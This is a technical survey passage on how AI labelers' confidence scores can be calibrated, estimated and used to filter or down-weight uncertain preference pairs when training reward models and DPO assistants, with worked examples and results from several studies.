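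Dividing every log-probability difference by the same number above 1 can correct general overconfidence, because it moves all the probabilities closer to an even split. This may improve soft labels, but it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so a filter that removes a fixed share of pairs will still remove the same ones.

Developers can also use a labeled sample to set a filter's cutoff. Badshah and colleagues choose the loosest cutoff at which the number of wrong verdicts among the accepted pairs is at most α times the number accepted, minus one, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate. With α at 0.10 and 1,000 accepted pairs, up to 99 may be wrong. Subtracting one allows for the possibility that the next pair is also wrong. In their tests, this rule kept the error rate on new pairs between 9.7 and 9.9 percent. The rule guarantees an error rate of at most α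 only on average, and only if the new pairs come from the same population as the sample, so a cutoff chosen on chat questions may fail on medical ones.

Badshah and colleagues excluded ties from their test sets, so these results show how well confidence identifies wrong verdicts on pairs that have a winner, but not whether it identifies ambiguous pairs. To test that, a developer needs several human verdicts per pair to compare p with the share of people who chose the first response. Wang and colleagues did this on MT-Bench with Llama 3.1 8B. Using the averaged probability instead of rounding it to a winner or a tie lowered the mean squared error from 0.222 to 0.155. Part of that gain may come simply from making wrong verdicts less extreme.

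### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers often ask a labeler to explain its reasoning before choosing. The explanation usually ends with something like "so response 1 is better", which makes the token for that choice very likely. The token's probability then measures how strongly the explanation implies the answer, rather than how uncertain the labeler was about the pair.

The probability a developer wants is an average over all the explanations the labeler might have written:

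p(1 | pair) = Σ P(explanation | pair) × p(1 | pair, explanation)

Suppose that in 68 of 100 runs on the ibuprofen pair, the labeler writes that the drug can raise blood pressure and then puts 0.99 on response 1. In the other 32 runs, it writes that an occasional dose is fine and puts 0.01 on response 1. The average is about 0.68, but any single run gives 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging one run in each order helps only a little, because the result can only be about 0, 0.5 or 1, which is no more informative than a check for swap consistency.

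Wang and colleagues measured this saturation in GPT-4o by calculating the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the two possible verdicts. An even split gives 0.5, and a 75–25 split gives 0.43. Reasoning reduced GPT-4o's average from 0.065 to 0.002 on RewardBench and from 0.114 to 0.012 on MT-Bench. Even without reasoning, GPT-4o put nearly all the probability on one verdict in most cases, and with reasoning almost no usable variation remained. Llama 3.1 8B kept more variation, with its average falling from 0.318 to 0.215 on RewardBench. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues addressed the same problem by clamping the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

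Reasoning can still produce better verdicts. It raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6 to 74.2 percent, although GPT-4o's fell from 90.5 to 88.6 percent. Its effect on bias is also mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that the small model Qwen 3 4B was 5 to 12 points more consistent under bias tests on difficult chat questions with its thinking mode on. Wang and colleagues found that asking for only a brief explanation made severe position bias more common.

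Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how this affects a reward model. They compared two sets of summary labels, one from a short prompt without reasoning and one from a detailed prompt that asked for it. The labels with reasoning agreed with people slightly more often, on 78.0 percent of pairs compared with 76.1 percent. But the reward model trained on the labels without reasoning was more accurate on new human preferences, at 77.9 percent compared with 74.2 percent. Softer labels are one possible reason, though the prompts also differed in detail. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the assistant trained with the reasoned labels 59 percent of the time, even though its reward model was less accurate.

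### Substitutes for token probabilities

Reasoning before answering pushes the labeler's token probabilities close to 0 or 1, and Norman and colleagues report that most providers don't release these probabilities. In either case, a developer needs another measure of confidence.

A developer can sample several explanations and average the resulting probabilities, which approximates the sum above. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples, agreement with people fell from 78.0 percent for a single run at temperature 0 to 76.2 percent at temperature 0.3 and 72.8 percent at temperature 1. Using four samples instead of 16 changed the result by no more than 0.4 points, which suggests that agreement fell because the higher temperature produced worse explanations. These figures measure only how often the labeler and people chose the same winner. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the averaged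 probabilities were better at identifying uncertain pairs, so a developer could still take the winner from the run at temperature 0 and use the samples to measure confidence.

Another option is to ask the labeler to state a probability. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities on 490 pairs. But the Qwen2.5-7B results show that a lower calibration error doesn't mean stated probabilities can rank verdicts by reliability.

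Scoring each response separately and taking the difference works less well. Landesberg had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, but it used about 20 values and gave both responses the same score in 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs. When asked to compare the same responses directly, it called 3.9 percent of the pairs ties. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favored one response, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5 percent of the time. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a pair is ambiguous.

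A developer using an open-weight labeler can also read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple linear model that uses the activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They tested it on labelers that reason before giving a verdict. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of these labelers. "Ten samples" means the share of ten runs that supported the most common verdict.

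| Labeler | Test set | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.182 to 0.224, depending on training | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

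In the second row's range, 0.224 is for the standard model and 0.182 is for a version fine-tuned for judging. Every other figure is for a standard model.

The probe did best on most of the harder tests and needed about a tenth of the computing power of repeated sampling. It had an advantage on the human preferences because Radharapu and colleagues trained it on pairs from the same dataset. It did worst on RewardBench, where its confidence estimates were too low. The labelers were usually right on that test, so their usual overconfidence happened to match their accuracy. Repeated sampling worked better for Qwen than for Llama on the human preferences, but Qwen scored both responses while Llama named a winner, so the difference may not come from the models themselves.

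Reasoning models have the same problem. Radharapu and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on human preferences and measured errors of 0.223 for stated confidence, 0.193 for ten samples and 0.171 for the probe. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 14 models on JudgeBench, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and also identified overconfidence as the main fault. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer labelers may be calibrated differently.

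Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict which response people prefer, rather than whether the labeler's verdict is right. They tested 50 open-weight labelers on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the response that looks better is worse. Averaged over both orders of the responses, the verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, while the probes reached 84.6 percent. Always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9 percent, so the probes may have relied partly on length. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels.

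On these pairs, the strength of a labeler's preference was worse than chance at flagging wrong verdicts, so a filter that kept the most confident labels would have favored the wrong ones. Ordinary preference data is less extreme. On Anthropic's human preference data for helpful and harmless dialogue, the probes matched human labels 55.5 percent of the time, while the order-averaged verdicts matched them 58.2 percent. On JudgeBench the two methods were about equal. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using probes when length alone predicts the human label at least 75 percent of the time, and advise rechecking that threshold on new data.

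These probes need human labels and access to the model's weights. Since they predict the preferred response, they work more like a small reward model built on the labeler than a measure of its confidence. Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probes' predictions as DPO training labels. On 80 test pairs from adversarial LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 78.7 percent accuracy when trained on probe labels, 46.3 percent when trained on the labeler's verdicts, and 82.5 percent when trained on human labels. On the less adversarial RewardBench 2, probe labels improved accuracy by only one to three points.

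## Dropping uncertain pairs before training

The simplest way to use confidence scores is to delete every pair that scores below a chosen threshold and train the reward model on the rest. This removes labels that are little better than guesses. It also leaves fewer and less varied pairs for training, because only those the labeler found easy remain.

### What a threshold removes

For the four invented pairs, a threshold of 0.2 keeps a pair if its averaged label probability is below 0.4 or above 0.6. The clear pair (confidence 0.92) and the leaning pair (0.36) pass, while the near tie and the order-driven pair (both 0.02) fail. A threshold of 0.6 requires a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, so only the clear pair passes. This stricter filter drops the ibuprofen question, which a pharmacist could have settled, and keeps the question about covert phone tracking, even though the reward model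 could probably have learned that preference from a few similar pairs.

The invented labeler from the previous section's calibration table illustrates the tradeoff over 1,000 pairs. The last column gives a rough signal-to-noise ratio, which is the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. This ratio would be a fair guide if every pair tested the same feature of the responses, such as politeness.

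| Confidence threshold | Pairs kept | Share correct | Correct labels deleted | Wrong labels deleted | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 72.5% | 0 | 0 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 900 | 74.7% | 53 | 47 | 14.8 |
| 0.6 | 700 | 78.6% | 175 | 125 | 15.1 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 82.0% | 315 | 185 | 14.3 |

Filtering deletes more correct labels than wrong ones at every threshold. The ratio still improves at first, because the correct and wrong labels on the least certain pairs nearly cancel out and mostly add noise. At 0.8 the remaining labels are the most accurate, but half the data is gone and the ratio is almost back to its starting value. The ratio also doesn't measure variety. If the 300 pairs deleted at 0.6 include most of those on drug interactions, the reward model learns little about that subject.

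Instead of setting a confidence threshold, a developer can keep a fixed share of pairs, such as the most confident 60 percent. The same threshold can delete very different numbers of pairs depending on the labeler. GPT-4o puts nearly all its probability on one response in most pairs, so a threshold of 0.6 would delete few of them, but it could delete most pairs from a labeler whose probabilities stay close to 0.5. Keeping a fixed share avoids this variation, but it deletes the same share of pairs whether the dataset is good or bad.

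Some developers instead drop the pairs where a model confidently predicts the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a filter for artificially altered pairs that keeps a pair only if a baseline reward model's probability is more than 0.2 away from the label. If the label says that response B won, the filter deletes the pair when the baseline gives B a 90 percent chance and keeps it when the baseline gives B 52 percent. This makes sense if the developer trusts the label more than the model, but with AI labels, the label itself is in doubt.

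### Ten reward models and a human-labeled dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, made an early and detailed study of what different parts of a preference dataset teach a reward model. They used human labels from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful response. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, averaged the result across the ten models, and called this average the preference strength.

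A pair about setting up a running routine had a strength of 0.003, because both responses just asked what the user had in mind. A pair in which one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other offered it had a strength of 9.16. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, so the ten models on average scored the response the crowd worker had rejected higher, even though they had trained on the worker's label.

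To check the measure, Wang and colleagues sorted a separate validation set by preference strength, divided it into groups of 500 pairs and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6 percent of pairs in the strongest group, 54.4 percent in the group near zero, and 16.4 percent in the group with the most negative strength. Preference strength can therefore help identify labels that are probably wrong as well as pairs that are close. An AI labeler's own confidence cannot identify its wrong labels, because the label is whichever response the labeler favored, so finding its confident mistakes takes a second model or a person.

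Wang and colleagues then split the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six did much better, but the model trained on the strongest tenth was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns. A filter that keeps only the most confident pairs could cause the same problem.

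Doing worse than chance suggests that the labels are wrong, but selection could produce the same result with correct labels. Suppose the longer response is better in 80 percent of pairs, and the ten models learn only to favor length. The bottom fifth would then contain the pairs in which the shorter response is better, all correctly labeled. A model trained only on those pairs would learn to favor shorter responses and score 20 percent on the validation set. GPT-4's low agreement with the weakest labels points to real errors. However, GPT-4 may favor length too, and it judged validation pairs that the ten models had not trained on, so the agreement figures may not apply to the training data.

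The same doubt applies to label flipping. Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the bottom 20 percent and retrained, and the new models did much better on the validation set. In the length example, flipping would also seem to work. It would teach the model that longer is better and raise its score to 80 percent, even though every flipped label would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues kept every pair in their full training runs. They compared ordinary training with flipping suspect labels, softening them, and adding a margin to the loss, which requires a wider reward gap where the preference is strong. They tested the results on three validation sets: the original human labels, GPT-4's labels for the same data, and the pairs on which the two agreed. On the human labels, ordinary training and the margin alone scored highest, peaking at around 4,500 steps before declining. On the other two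 sets, the scores of these two methods fluctuated widely, while the methods that flipped or softened labels stayed steady. Most of the differences between methods came from pairs that were ambiguous or probably mislabeled, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on who labeled the uncertain pairs in the validation sets.

Their closest test of a filter was a supplementary experiment with training sets that grew from either end of the ranking. When they started with the strongest pairs, validation accuracy did not fall during training on the sets that contained no suspect pairs. When they started with the weakest, the model needed a large amount of good data to recover. They did not compare these sets with random ones of the same size.

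Reward models can also miss errors in the data they were trained on. A model that memorizes a wrong label gives the pair a positive gap, which hides the error, and ten models trained on the same pairs are likely to share many such mistakes. The problem is worse with AI labels, because if the labeler consistently favors longer responses, all ten models will learn to do the same and its wrong labels will look like strong preferences. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes an alternative in which six public reward models vote on each label without training on the dataset.

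### A filter compared with random deletion

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, did test deletion, again with the human labels in HH-RLHF. They justify the filter by comparing the loss on a hard label with the loss on the true probability p that the labeled winner is better. For a reward gap d in favor of that winner, the two losses differ by

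(1 − p) × d

The difference is 0.5 for a tie that the model gives a gap of 1, and 0.15 for a pair with a p of 0.95 and a gap of 3. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset and split the average into one factor for the probabilities and one for the gaps. The first factor is small when the probabilities are high and similar, so they recommend keeping pairs with large and consistent gaps. But the split is valid only if the probability p and the gap d are unrelated, and in a useful reward model they rise together, so the derivation supports trying the filter but doesn't prove that it works.

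Lin and colleagues set aside 40,000 of the 160,000 pairs for reinforcement learning and trained an initial reward model on the rest. They ranked the training pairs by the absolute size of that model's reward gap and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40 percent to the top 90 percent. Because the filter ignores the direction of the gap, it keeps pairs where the model scores the response humans rejected far above the one they preferred. Lin and colleagues also trained a reward model on a random subset of each size.

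GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each to test whether the reward gap tracks ambiguity. Its 12 judgments all agreed on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with less than 40 percent in the fifth with the smallest. The reward gap is therefore only loosely related to an AI labeler's vote share, and a filter based on one will delete many pairs that a filter based on the other would keep.

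For Llama 2 7B, the filtered and random subsets produced reward models with similar accuracy on 1,000 test pairs. The filtered models did better on what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. This measure can rise without the rankings improving. A model that ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly, always with a gap of 1 between the two responses' scores, has a calibrated accuracy of 59 percent. If every gap widens to 3, the figure rises to 68 percent, although the model still makes the same mistakes. Training on pairs with wide gaps could well have this effect.

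The assistants trained with the filtered reward models did improve. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to the ones people had chosen in the dataset. The share of reward-model training pairs kept after filtering is in brackets.

| Assistant | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
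| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Each subset figure is the best of several retention levels, which makes both methods look better than they are. For Mistral, a random 60 percent of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, probably by luck, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that a method works. The filter's lead over the best random subset was larger, at 6 to 9 points. Oddly, the filter produced better assistants despite similar accuracy. One possible reason is that wider reward gaps change the assistant more during reinforcement learning, in which case a developer might get some of the same benefit by rescaling the rewards.

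### What near-even labels do in a simulation

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can control how ambiguous the labels are. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) represented each prompt as ten random numbers with two possible responses, and set the true rewards with a fixed formula. Simulated labelers chose between the responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Luo and colleagues then replaced the probabilities for 10 to 80 percent of the 16,384 training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, which made those labels nearly random.

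Regret here is the true reward of the better response minus the true reward of the one the trained model picks, averaged over an untouched test set. It rose and became more variable as the share of near-even labels increased.

The experiment shows that near-even labels are worse than clear ones, but not that deleting them helps. The number of training pairs stayed the same, so each added ambiguous label replaced a clear one, whereas a filter only removes pairs. Testing a filter would require comparing 16,384 pairs, half of them near-even, with the 8,192 clear pairs alone. By the signal-to-noise ratio used above, training on the smaller set should work better, because the near-even half adds noise and has barely more correct labels than wrong ones. This assumes that the filter removes exactly the near-even half. The simulation also differs from real ambiguity, because Luo and colleagues made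 pairs ambiguous regardless of how far apart the true rewards were.

Their theory has a similar gap. It bounds regret by a constant times the reward model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when near-even comparisons are rarer. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α nears 1. But α describes the prompts on which the reward model will be used, and deleting close comparisons from the training data does not make them rarer there.

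### Filters in direct policy training

Two other studies trained assistants with DPO, so their evidence about reward models is indirect. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's quality scores. Their filter uses the frozen reference model that DPO already requires. They divide each response's log probability under that model by its length, then keep the pair if the two results differ by at least a threshold δ. At a δ of 1, one response's typical probability per token must be at least 2.7 times the other's.

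The filter doesn't consider which response the reference model finds more probable. Even so, the average difference between GPT-4's quality scores grew as Diwan and colleagues raised the threshold. The scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the assistant's answers, also improved:

| Assistant | All pairs | Filtered subsets (share of pairs kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%), 6.97 (48%), 6.99 (21%) |
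| Llama 3 8B | 7.40 | 7.77 (57%), 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | 7.88 (57%), 7.85 (48%) |

No single threshold was best for all three assistants. The gains were largest in coding, math and reasoning, which is some evidence that the filter does not remove everything difficult. But Diwan and colleagues did not compare the filtered data with random subsets, so part of the gain may come from training on less data. GPT-4 also supplied both the training labels and the grades.

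In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how the type of labeling error affects a filter. They took a large reward model's scores as the true rewards and used them to simulate three kinds of unreliable labeler. The random labeler reverses a fixed share of labels regardless of the pair. The stochastic labeler makes more mistakes when the two true rewards are close. The Gaussian labeler adds random error to each reward before comparing them, so it also fails mostly on close pairs.

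Confidence in a pair was the sigmoid of the size of its true reward gap, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1. A threshold of 0.8 on this scale is equivalent to 0.6 on the |2p − 1| scale. With the stochastic and Gaussian labelers, dropping pairs below 0.8 improved the assistant at every error rate on both summarization and dialogue, even though it removed more than half the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 made the results worse for every labeler because too little data remained. With the random labeler, filtering did not help at any threshold because the pairs it kept had the same share of wrong labels as the full set.

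In the summarization task's settings with 20 percent of all labels wrong, the stochastic labeler chose the worse response 50 percent of the time on an exact tie, 18 percent for a pair at the 0.8 threshold, and 4 percent at 0.95. The random labeler would be wrong 20 percent of the time in all three cases.

These results are probably a best case for the filter, because the same reward model determined the true winner, measured the confidence and judged the trained assistants. A real labeler's confidence is only an estimate. None of the three simulated labelers has a consistent bias, such as favoring longer responses. Such a bias produces confident errors, which a filter would keep.

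### Filtering by the labeler's own confidence

The most direct test would be to label the pairs with a language model, drop those where its probabilities are nearly even, and evaluate a reward model trained on the rest. One of the closest published experiments used a much simpler labeler. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) combined rules based on length, readability, vocabulary and other surface features into a statistical model that gives the probability that each response is preferred. They then trained reward models on a small set of original labels plus the most confident automatic labels.

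Hauptvogel and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,419 original labels from UltraFeedback, and it had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 61.3 percent. Adding the 1,890 most confident automatic labels raised the score to 63.4, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3. With 4,828 original labels, the best result was only 0.4 points above the baseline. On the human-labeled HH-RLHF, automatic labels gave no improvement when training started with 5 or 10 percent of the original labels. On MT-Bench, by contrast, the best score came with 16,522 automatic labels on newly generated pairs, although the test set had only 386 examples.

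The drop from 63.4 to 59.3 is consistent with the case for filtering, because a larger but less certain dataset gave a worse reward model. But the datasets differed in both size and confidence, and Hauptvogel and colleagues had no random sample of 1,890 automatic labels for comparison. Their labeler was also right on only about 57 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs. If the labeler were a much more accurate language model, filtering could discard more correct labels.

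Language models make more errors when their confidence is low, at least on ordinary data, and a useful filter requires this. *CAMEL* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy rises sharply with the difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, collected 20 verdicts per pair from each of two large open-weight models and found that human annotators agreed with one another more often on pairs where the models were more consistent. These results show that a filter can find less reliable labels, but they do not show that removing those labels improves a reward model.

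Other experiments test this less directly. Quan filtered AI labels by swap consistency but also changed other parts of the training. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), excluding tied pairs made reward models more accurate, but the ties came from human ratings of research hypotheses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports better results from the most confident 30 percent of a small model's labels than from all of them, but the results are for aligned assistants rather than reward models. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a reward model's confidence to decide which pairs to judge again.

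### What a fair test needs

The main experiments differ in who labeled the pairs, which signal selected them and what the researchers trained:

| Study | Labels | Signal | Model trained | Random subset of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Average reward gap of ten models | Reward model | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Crowd workers | Absolute reward gap of one model | Reward model, then assistant | Yes |
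| Luo and colleagues | Simulated | None, no pairs deleted | Small reward network | Not applicable |
| Diwan and colleagues | GPT-4 scores | Reference model's probabilities | Assistant, with DPO | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated | True reward gap | Assistant, with DPO | No |
| Hauptvogel and colleagues | Combined rules | Labeler's own confidence | Reward model | No |

A filtered set should be compared with a random subset of the same size. Deleting pairs changes both the quality and the quantity of the data, and a comparison with the full set cannot separate the two effects. The random subset should also have the same mix of subjects. Lin and colleagues kept the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant because a filter that happened to favor one kind would otherwise produce a different sort of reward model.

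Each comparison also needs several training runs with different random seeds. When Gao and colleagues measured the effect of labeling errors, they repeated each experiment five to ten times and reported confidence intervals. Even without variation between training runs, an accuracy of 70 percent measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point gain from a single run is weak evidence.

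The test labels should come from a different source than the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, because the model can learn their quirks. The risk is greater when a single AI model supplies every label. If that labeler favors longer responses, it will tend to be most confident on pairs that differ greatly in length. The filter keeps those pairs, the reward model learns to prefer longer responses, and the same labeler then scores this as an improvement.

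Finally, the test set should include the kinds of pairs that the filter deletes, and accuracy should be reported separately at each level of confidence. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reports accuracy this way for a reward model trained on AI labels, using 500 pairs at each of four levels of human confidence. A single overall accuracy figure can mislead. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains three reward models and tests them on 1,000 pairs with reliable human labels. The AI labeler is confident on 600 of these pairs and uncertain on 400.

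| Training data | Accuracy on 600 confident pairs | Accuracy on 400 uncertain pairs | Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pairs | 85% | 65% | 77.0% |
| 30,000 most confident pairs | 88% | 52% | 73.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 84% | 63% | 75.6% |

If the developer applies the same filter to the test set, they see only the first column of results, where filtering seems to improve accuracy by three points. On all 1,000 pairs, filtering lowers accuracy by 3.4 points compared with training on the full dataset and by two points compared with training on the random subset. The most misleading comparison is between accuracy before filtering either set (77 percent) and accuracy after filtering both (88 percent). Eight of those 11 points come from making the test easier, since the original reward model already scores 85 percent on the confident pairs.

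There is still good reason to remove exact ties from a test set, because their reference labels are random and no reward model can be expected to match them more than half the time. If all 400 uncertain pairs were ties, the difference between 65 and 52 percent would only show how well each model reproduced the labelers' habits. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove ties from their benchmark of agent trajectories without removing everything difficult. To tell ties from hard pairs, a developer needs several people to judge each uncertain test pair. The reward model should choose the same response as the judges when they agree, and its reward gap should be close to zero when they split evenly.

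## Giving uncertain pairs less weight

A confidence threshold of 0.6 keeps a pair with a confidence of 0.61 in full and deletes one with 0.59. Weighting is a gradual version of the same idea. The developer keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a weight w, usually the confidence itself:

weighted loss = −w · log σ(d)

where d is the reward gap in favor of the labeled winner. A weight of 0 drops the pair and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged.

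When p is averaged over both orders, the four invented pairs get weights of 0.92 (clear pair), 0.02 (near tie), 0.02 (order-driven pair) and 0.36 (leaning pair). The leaning pair, on ibuprofen, would fail a threshold of 0.6, but with weighting it counts about two fifths as much as the clear pair. The order-driven pair still gets almost no weight because its average p looks the same as a tie's.

### What weighting costs in data

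Uneven weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the four pairs it is 1.32² / 0.977, or about 1.8, so random labeling errors average out about as well as they would over 1.8 equally weighted pairs.

The four-pair example is an extreme case. For the invented labeler in the calibration table, which has 1,000 pairs, the average weight is 0.70 and the effective sample size is 854. With weights, the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section becomes the weighted count of correct labels minus the weighted count of wrong ones, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weighting this labeler's pairs by confidence gives a ratio of 15.7, compared with 14.2 for equal weights and 15.1 for the best threshold. The ratio is highest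 when each weight is proportional to the share of correct labels at that confidence minus the share of wrong ones. For a calibrated labeler, that difference equals |2p − 1|, which is a good reason to use the confidence as the weight. Like the original ratio, this one ignores how varied the pairs are.

A developer without token probabilities can use the vote share in place of p, but ties get too much weight when there are only a few votes. Five verdicts can't split evenly, so even a 3–2 result gets a weight of 0.2. Averaged over all possible outcomes, a pair with a true vote share of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.375, nearly half the 0.80 for a pair with a true vote share of 0.9. With 20 votes, the tied pair's average weight falls to 0.18. Weighting also does little if the labeler is almost always certain, as GPT-4o is, because most weights are then close to 1.

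### A weaker push in the same direction

Giving a hard label less weight slows learning from it, but the loss still favors a wider gap, because its slope, w(σ(d) − 1), is negative at every finite gap d. At a gap of about 0.75, where a soft label would stop widening the leaning pair's gap, a hard label with a weight of 0.36 still has a slope of −0.12 and keeps widening it.

A weaker push may be enough for ties. Without weights, a tie at a gap of 0 pushes about ten times as hard as a clear pair at a gap of 3. With a weight of 0.02 for the tie and 0.92 for the clear pair, the tie pushes with a force of 0.01 and the clear pair with 0.04. Training on the tie alone in small steps would take 50 times as many steps to reach any given gap as it would without weights. This makes the tie almost harmless over a single pass through the data, though a large model could still memorize it over many passes.

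Adam, a common optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so only the relative weights matter. With plain gradient descent, an average weight of 0.70 also makes the updates smaller overall, so the developer should rescale the weights to average 1 before comparing the result with unweighted training.

### Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested confidence weights at length in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), trains an assistant directly on the weighted pairs, without a reward model. The labeler is a very small language model, either OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. Afzali and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 30 percent of a human-labeled dataset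 and had it label the other 70 percent. Each pair's weight is

w = 2 · (σ(g) − 0.5)

where g is the labeler's score for the response it prefers minus its score for the other. This is |2p − 1| with p = σ(g). A score gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

The idea came from a filtering experiment on HH-RLHF. Afzali and colleagues kept only the labeler's most confident pairs and trained larger models on them with DPO. They measured how often a separate, public reward model scored a trained model's response above the one it gave before DPO. The figures are averages over three versions of the dataset (harmlessness, helpfulness and both combined).

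| Assistant | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 70.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 60.4% |

The most confident 30 percent of the AI labels scored 3 to 6 points higher than the full set. The comparison did not include a random 30 percent.

Afzali and colleagues then kept all the pairs and weighted them. They applied the weights to DPO and two of its variants, IPO and rDPO. IPO trains toward a fixed reward gap, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. rDPO corrects for an assumed share of reversed labels. The next table averages results across HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. The unweighted method in it is an earlier method that also uses a small model's labels.

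| Assistant and method | Human labels | Unweighted AI labels | Weighted AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT 13B, rDPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rDPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Weighting did best in every row, beating human labels by an average of 3.3 points, though the human labels in these runs covered only the same 70 percent of the pairs. Afzali and colleagues also compared CW-PO with DPO on the whole human-labeled dataset. Across four datasets, CW-PO averaged 68.8 percent against DPO's 66.4 with OPT 1.3B, and 70.6 against 65.1 with Qwen2.5 7B. But on the combined HH-RLHF data, OPT 1.3B did worse with CW-PO, at 69.9 percent against 71.9. With a labeler trained on only 20 percent of the human labels, CW-PO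 still scored 70.3 percent, against 69.7 for DPO on all of them.

The form of the weight also made a difference. The table shows four versions with Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the three versions of HH-RLHF.

| Weight for a score gap g | At g = 0 | At g = 1 | At g = 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · (σ(g) − 0.5) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 72.7% |
| σ(g) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 69.4% |
| g, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 68.4% |
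| 0.2 · g, capped at 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 70.1% |

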